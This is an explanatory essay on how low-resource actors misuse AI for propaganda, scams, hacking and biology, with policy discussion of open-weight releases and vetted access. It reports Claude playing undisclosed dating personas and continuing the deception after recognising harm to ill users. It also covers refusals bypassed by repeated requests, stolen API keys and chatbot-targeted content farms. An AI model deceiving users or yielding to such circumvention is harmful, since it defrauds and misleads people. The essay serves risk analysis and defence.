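Chatbots can spread a false claim to people whom social media view counts miss. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people saw it on X in a day, before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. There were almost no reliable reports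 yet, so the chatbots had little else to draw on. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and the video had already reached a large human audience.

Other operators do seem to write for machines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. The French agency likewise designed its articles to raise its sites' rankings in search results.

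The most plausible way for volume itself to bring influence is through search engines and chatbots, which may use a page that no person has ever visited. A propagandist with no followers could therefore still reach people by filling a gap on an obscure subject. A small downloaded model could write such pages as well as a hosted one could. How often this works is unknown, and subjects that already have good sources would be much harder to influence.

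Engagement counts are also a poor measure of influence when the intended audience is tiny, since abuse aimed at one person can work even if nobody else reads it. The Chinese police unit that campaigned against Sanae Takaichi got almost no reaction to most of its posts, but it also reported that some dissidents posted less or gave up after being harassed. OpenAI could not confirm all of these reports but warned against taking them lightly.

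Local politics is similar. In a neighbourhood group with 300 members, 30 fake accounts would match the ratio of one operator to ten civilians that Olejnik and colleagues assumed, and one person with a language model could plausibly keep them all active. An operation whose posts never left the group would rate Category One, even if it changed the result of a close local vote.

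## Scams, hacking and biological harm

Propagandists can manage with small, old models, so keeping the newest weights private does little to stop them. Keeping weights private should matter more for harms that need a stronger model. Scams need about as capable a model as propaganda does, while hacking benefits from a more capable one. Biological weapons are so hard to make that it is unclear whether any model yet gives an amateur enough help.

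### Scams

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised them as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep sending messages. The studio divided the work among several models and hired people:

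- Claude played the personas and wrote about 2.36 million messages. It had instructions never to reveal that they were automated.
- A small model from another developer suggested three replies at a time to the hired workers, who tapped one to send it. It also scored faces for attractiveness and moderated photos and voice recordings.
- An image-editing model made the personas' pictures.
- The hired workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which persuaded suspicious users that the app was real.

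A person writing one message a minute would produce 480 in an eight-hour day, so the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers to match Claude's output. If each message required a model to read 1,000 tokens of conversation and write 50, the two weeks would cost about $2,700 at Amazon's prices for its open-weight model Ergo, or 11 cents per person contacted.

Claude's safeguards did almost nothing to stop the studio. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including when users disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied as the persona.

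The personas moved through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, which a mid-sized open-weight model could probably follow. The studio already used a small model for short replies. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether a small model could have kept up the longer conversations, but a scammer can tolerate many clumsy ones as long as some people pay. Anthropic also wouldn't see a scammer who used a downloaded model.

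Volume matters more for fraud than for propaganda. A propagandist has to change what a community believes or does, whereas a scammer earns a little from each victim, so twice as many conversations can bring in nearly twice as much money. Scammers still have to reach those victims, which the studio did through Apple's and Google's app stores, disguising its apps during review. App stores and payment companies can cut off a fraud like this no matter which model writes the messages.

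The studio had employees and paid workers, so it wasn't a low-resource actor. But a lone scammer could buy similar help. In 2025 Anthropic found someone running a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Customers of such a service need no technical skill, and its operator could run it on an open-weight model.

### Hacking

Breaking into a computer network takes a series of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it would complete about 3% of its attacks. At 98% per step, it would complete about 52%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, but a modest improvement in a model can still matter far more for hacking than for a batch of political posts.

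Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Working alone, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also published a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement, using tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks and the new thefts. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from other customers, so the activist paid nothing for Claude and the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

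An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown security flaws around the clock. One automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month.

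Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* went further, reporting that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases better support a narrower claim, that a capable person can now do the work of a team. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist was short of money and staff but not obviously of skill. The best evidence that less skill is needed comes from the criminals, who often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the model. Still, Anthropic describes no complete beginner who ran a campaign like these, and it relies on judgement, without measurements, when it compares what attackers can do now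 with what they could do a year earlier.

All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the attackers evidently did not need the best model available. That weakens the case for keeping weights private, because open-weight models now match some of the Opus models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in the summer of 2026 with two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. In the second, each model had ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

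| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated 32-step attack | Cost of one simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

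The same simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack on a well-guarded company would be harder for all these models.

The open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

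A later measurement gave a similar lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model on its hacking index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a shorter lag of four months for general ability, so withholding weights delays hackers somewhat more than it delays other users.

Open-weight models could still fall further behind closed ones in hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. At a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models would catch up by about November, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether they can repeat those jumps. Some developers may also deliberately limit their models' hacking ability, as Moonshot did when it filtered hacking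 material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. This goes too far if defenders use the half-year delay well, since that is long enough to find and fix many flaws. But fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which a small group could afford. A head start therefore protects people only if the fixes reach their computers quickly, and many organisations are slow to update.

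### Whether models help novices in biology

Making a biological weapon requires knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. A language model can directly supply only the knowledge. Researchers call the improvement a model gives over the internet alone "uplift", and they have measured it in both computer-based and laboratory tasks.

Novices gain the most from models on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training, and the researchers assigned each to one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without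 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favors the novices in that comparison.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices got less out of the models than they could have. Safeguards did not cause this shortfall, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining potentially dangerous information.

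Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

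| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

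The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had designed it assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was still far larger than earlier laboratory studies, which had ten participants or fewer. One of these, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that asked staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein.

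Models may help less in a laboratory because novices can't tell when an answer is wrong. Participants often received incorrect genetic sequences, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to handle things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a struggling biology student might be a greater concern than a complete amateur.

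Some researchers think the need for practical skill offers less protection than it seems. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That example involves chemistry rather than virology, but the trial by Hong and colleagues gives the argument some support, because nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without a model. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and did not include buying materials. Obtaining a laboratory and materials would be a serious obstacle for a person with little money.

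The models have also improved since these trials. In April 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with their biological filters off. The model scored above every human expert on tests of expert-level knowledge. These scores don't show how much GPT-5.5 would help a novice in a laboratory, since the 2025 models also did well on written tests. But the trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence about models from mid-2025 than models from late 2026.

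### How developers decide whether to release weights

Developers of closed models have started to add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Anthropic acted partly because of a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people with the model did 2.53 times as well as those without it, a figure listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

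An uncertain result is a bigger problem for a developer that wants to publish weights, because it can't tighten the safeguards after release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a larger safety margin, so that the developer pauses to reconsider at a lower level of dangerous ability than it would for a hosted model. They also advise developers to consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it, and how well society could cope.

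Developers often compare a new model with what people can already get. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). People could therefore download models with much the same knowledge as those Hong and colleagues were testing that summer. Comparisons like this test marginal risk, so they are open to NTIA's objection that each release can add little while the total risk keeps growing.

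Reflection, an American developer, evaluated its first open-weight model, Beam, for risks including biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists outside tests before release, including an independent test of hacking ability by the company Irregular. On average, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures apply to the model as Reflection published it, but someone who downloads Beam can retrain it to stop refusing.

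Smaller developers rely on simpler checks. The Swiss universities behind Apertus 1.5, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, tested it by hand for help with weapons, hacking and information operations before its release. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone who downloads the model must first accept an acceptable use policy. This creates a record and lets the developers send users updates, but it won't stop anyone willing to accept the policy, and the licence allows people to pass on copies.

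### Releases limited to vetted users

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for a public API can offer it only to people and organisations it has checked. Users still send requests to a hosted model through an API, but first they have to show who they are and why they need the model. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 were similar. Anthropic has used this level of access for its Mythos models. OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio was narrower, lasting only a week and covering only testing.

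Vetting addresses a problem that filters can't solve. Anthropic reports that one customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Claude helped because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen it. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The filter let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it was built to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, with checks on their institutions and stored records of their requests.

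This would exclude nearly all low-resource actors, who seldom have an institution to vouch for them. It would also exclude honest people without that backing, such as independent security researchers. Vetting might not have stopped the people in Anthropic's biology cases, who were working scientists, some in credible institutions or state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. A check on credentials alone might have let several of them in, though Anthropic could still have rejected them because of the countries they worked in.

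Anthropic has reported no misuse of Mythos, either for hacking or for training other models. But a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of these attempts to reach the model worked, although the criminal stole other companies' API keys. Limiting a model to vetted users therefore also depends on the security of every customer and outside tester with access.

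When a model has few users, a lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that its safeguards work. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse a model and that 2,000 people have access to it. The expected number of cases is 0.2, so there would be an 82% chance of no serious misuse even without safeguards. Vetted users are also less likely than average to be criminals. Fable is a better test of safeguards because anyone can sign up for it, and the only misuse Anthropic reported was Zhipu's attempt to copy its skills. But Fable had been available for only about two months when the period covered by Anthropic's report ended.

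In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order also restricted who could use these models, requiring a licence for foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a crude form of vetting because it ignored what users wanted the models for. It would have kept out an honest security researcher in Japan but not an American criminal. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 as well as the public Fable 5, perhaps because even a vetted American company can have foreign employees.

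The White House's voluntary testing framework focuses on hacking, where a delay can help defenders most, but it exempts American open-weight models. A company could therefore release an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without prior government testing, and nobody could later recall the copies people had already downloaded.
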